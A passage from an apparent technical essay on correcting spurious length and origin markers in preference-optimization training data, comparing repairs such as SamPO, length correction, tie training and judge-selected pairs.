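If length is the only marker that matters, a developer can correct the loss without reading the answers. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer can contribute more to the margin. One correction, SamPO, computes the margin from an equal number of tokens sampled from each answer. Other corrections add a length term to the margin or, as in the size-rule studies, divide by length.

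Yamamoto and Kawahara found that SamPO raised accuracy on the stories to 57.3%, a gain about a third as large as their own method's. But the policy's answers shrank to two words that gave only the chosen option, so the correction hadn't removed the policy's length bias. Length corrections also leave other markers in place and can weaken the useful part of a length difference.

### The knowledge behind each repair

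Drawing answers from more models, as Curci and colleagues did, can weaken markers without anyone identifying them. The other repairs need information that a source rule doesn't provide:

| Repair | What someone has to know | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Revising one answer | How to improve an answer and leave the rest alone | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Selecting pairs by DCRM | Which answer is better, and by how much | A reward model |
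| Tie training | Which answers are equally good, and which features should not matter | The experimenters, who generated the hotels |
| Selective tie learning | How to change a marker without changing quality | The experimenters |
| Style-debiased DPO | Whether the rejected answer is right | gpt-5-mini |
| Length correction | Whether extra length reflects quality | The developer's assumption |

Most of these methods bring back a judge, either a person or a model. Noise-robust losses don't need one, but they can't distinguish a marker from the property. A developer who has a judge read every pair loses the rule's main advantage and could use the judge's labels directly. If the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, the developer could also use it to pair a right and a wrong answer from the same source, which would remove most markers of origin.

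An easier judgment is enough for tie training, because finding a tie only requires seeing that two answers agree, which often takes no knowledge of the subject. Anyone can see that two answers give the same year for a treaty without knowing when it was signed. In the search data, both answers are right in 54% of pairs, so for questions with a single short answer, this check would find nearly all of the ties. Labeling those pairs at random would remove most of the phrase's advantage, and the developer would still rely on the search tool making the model right more often.
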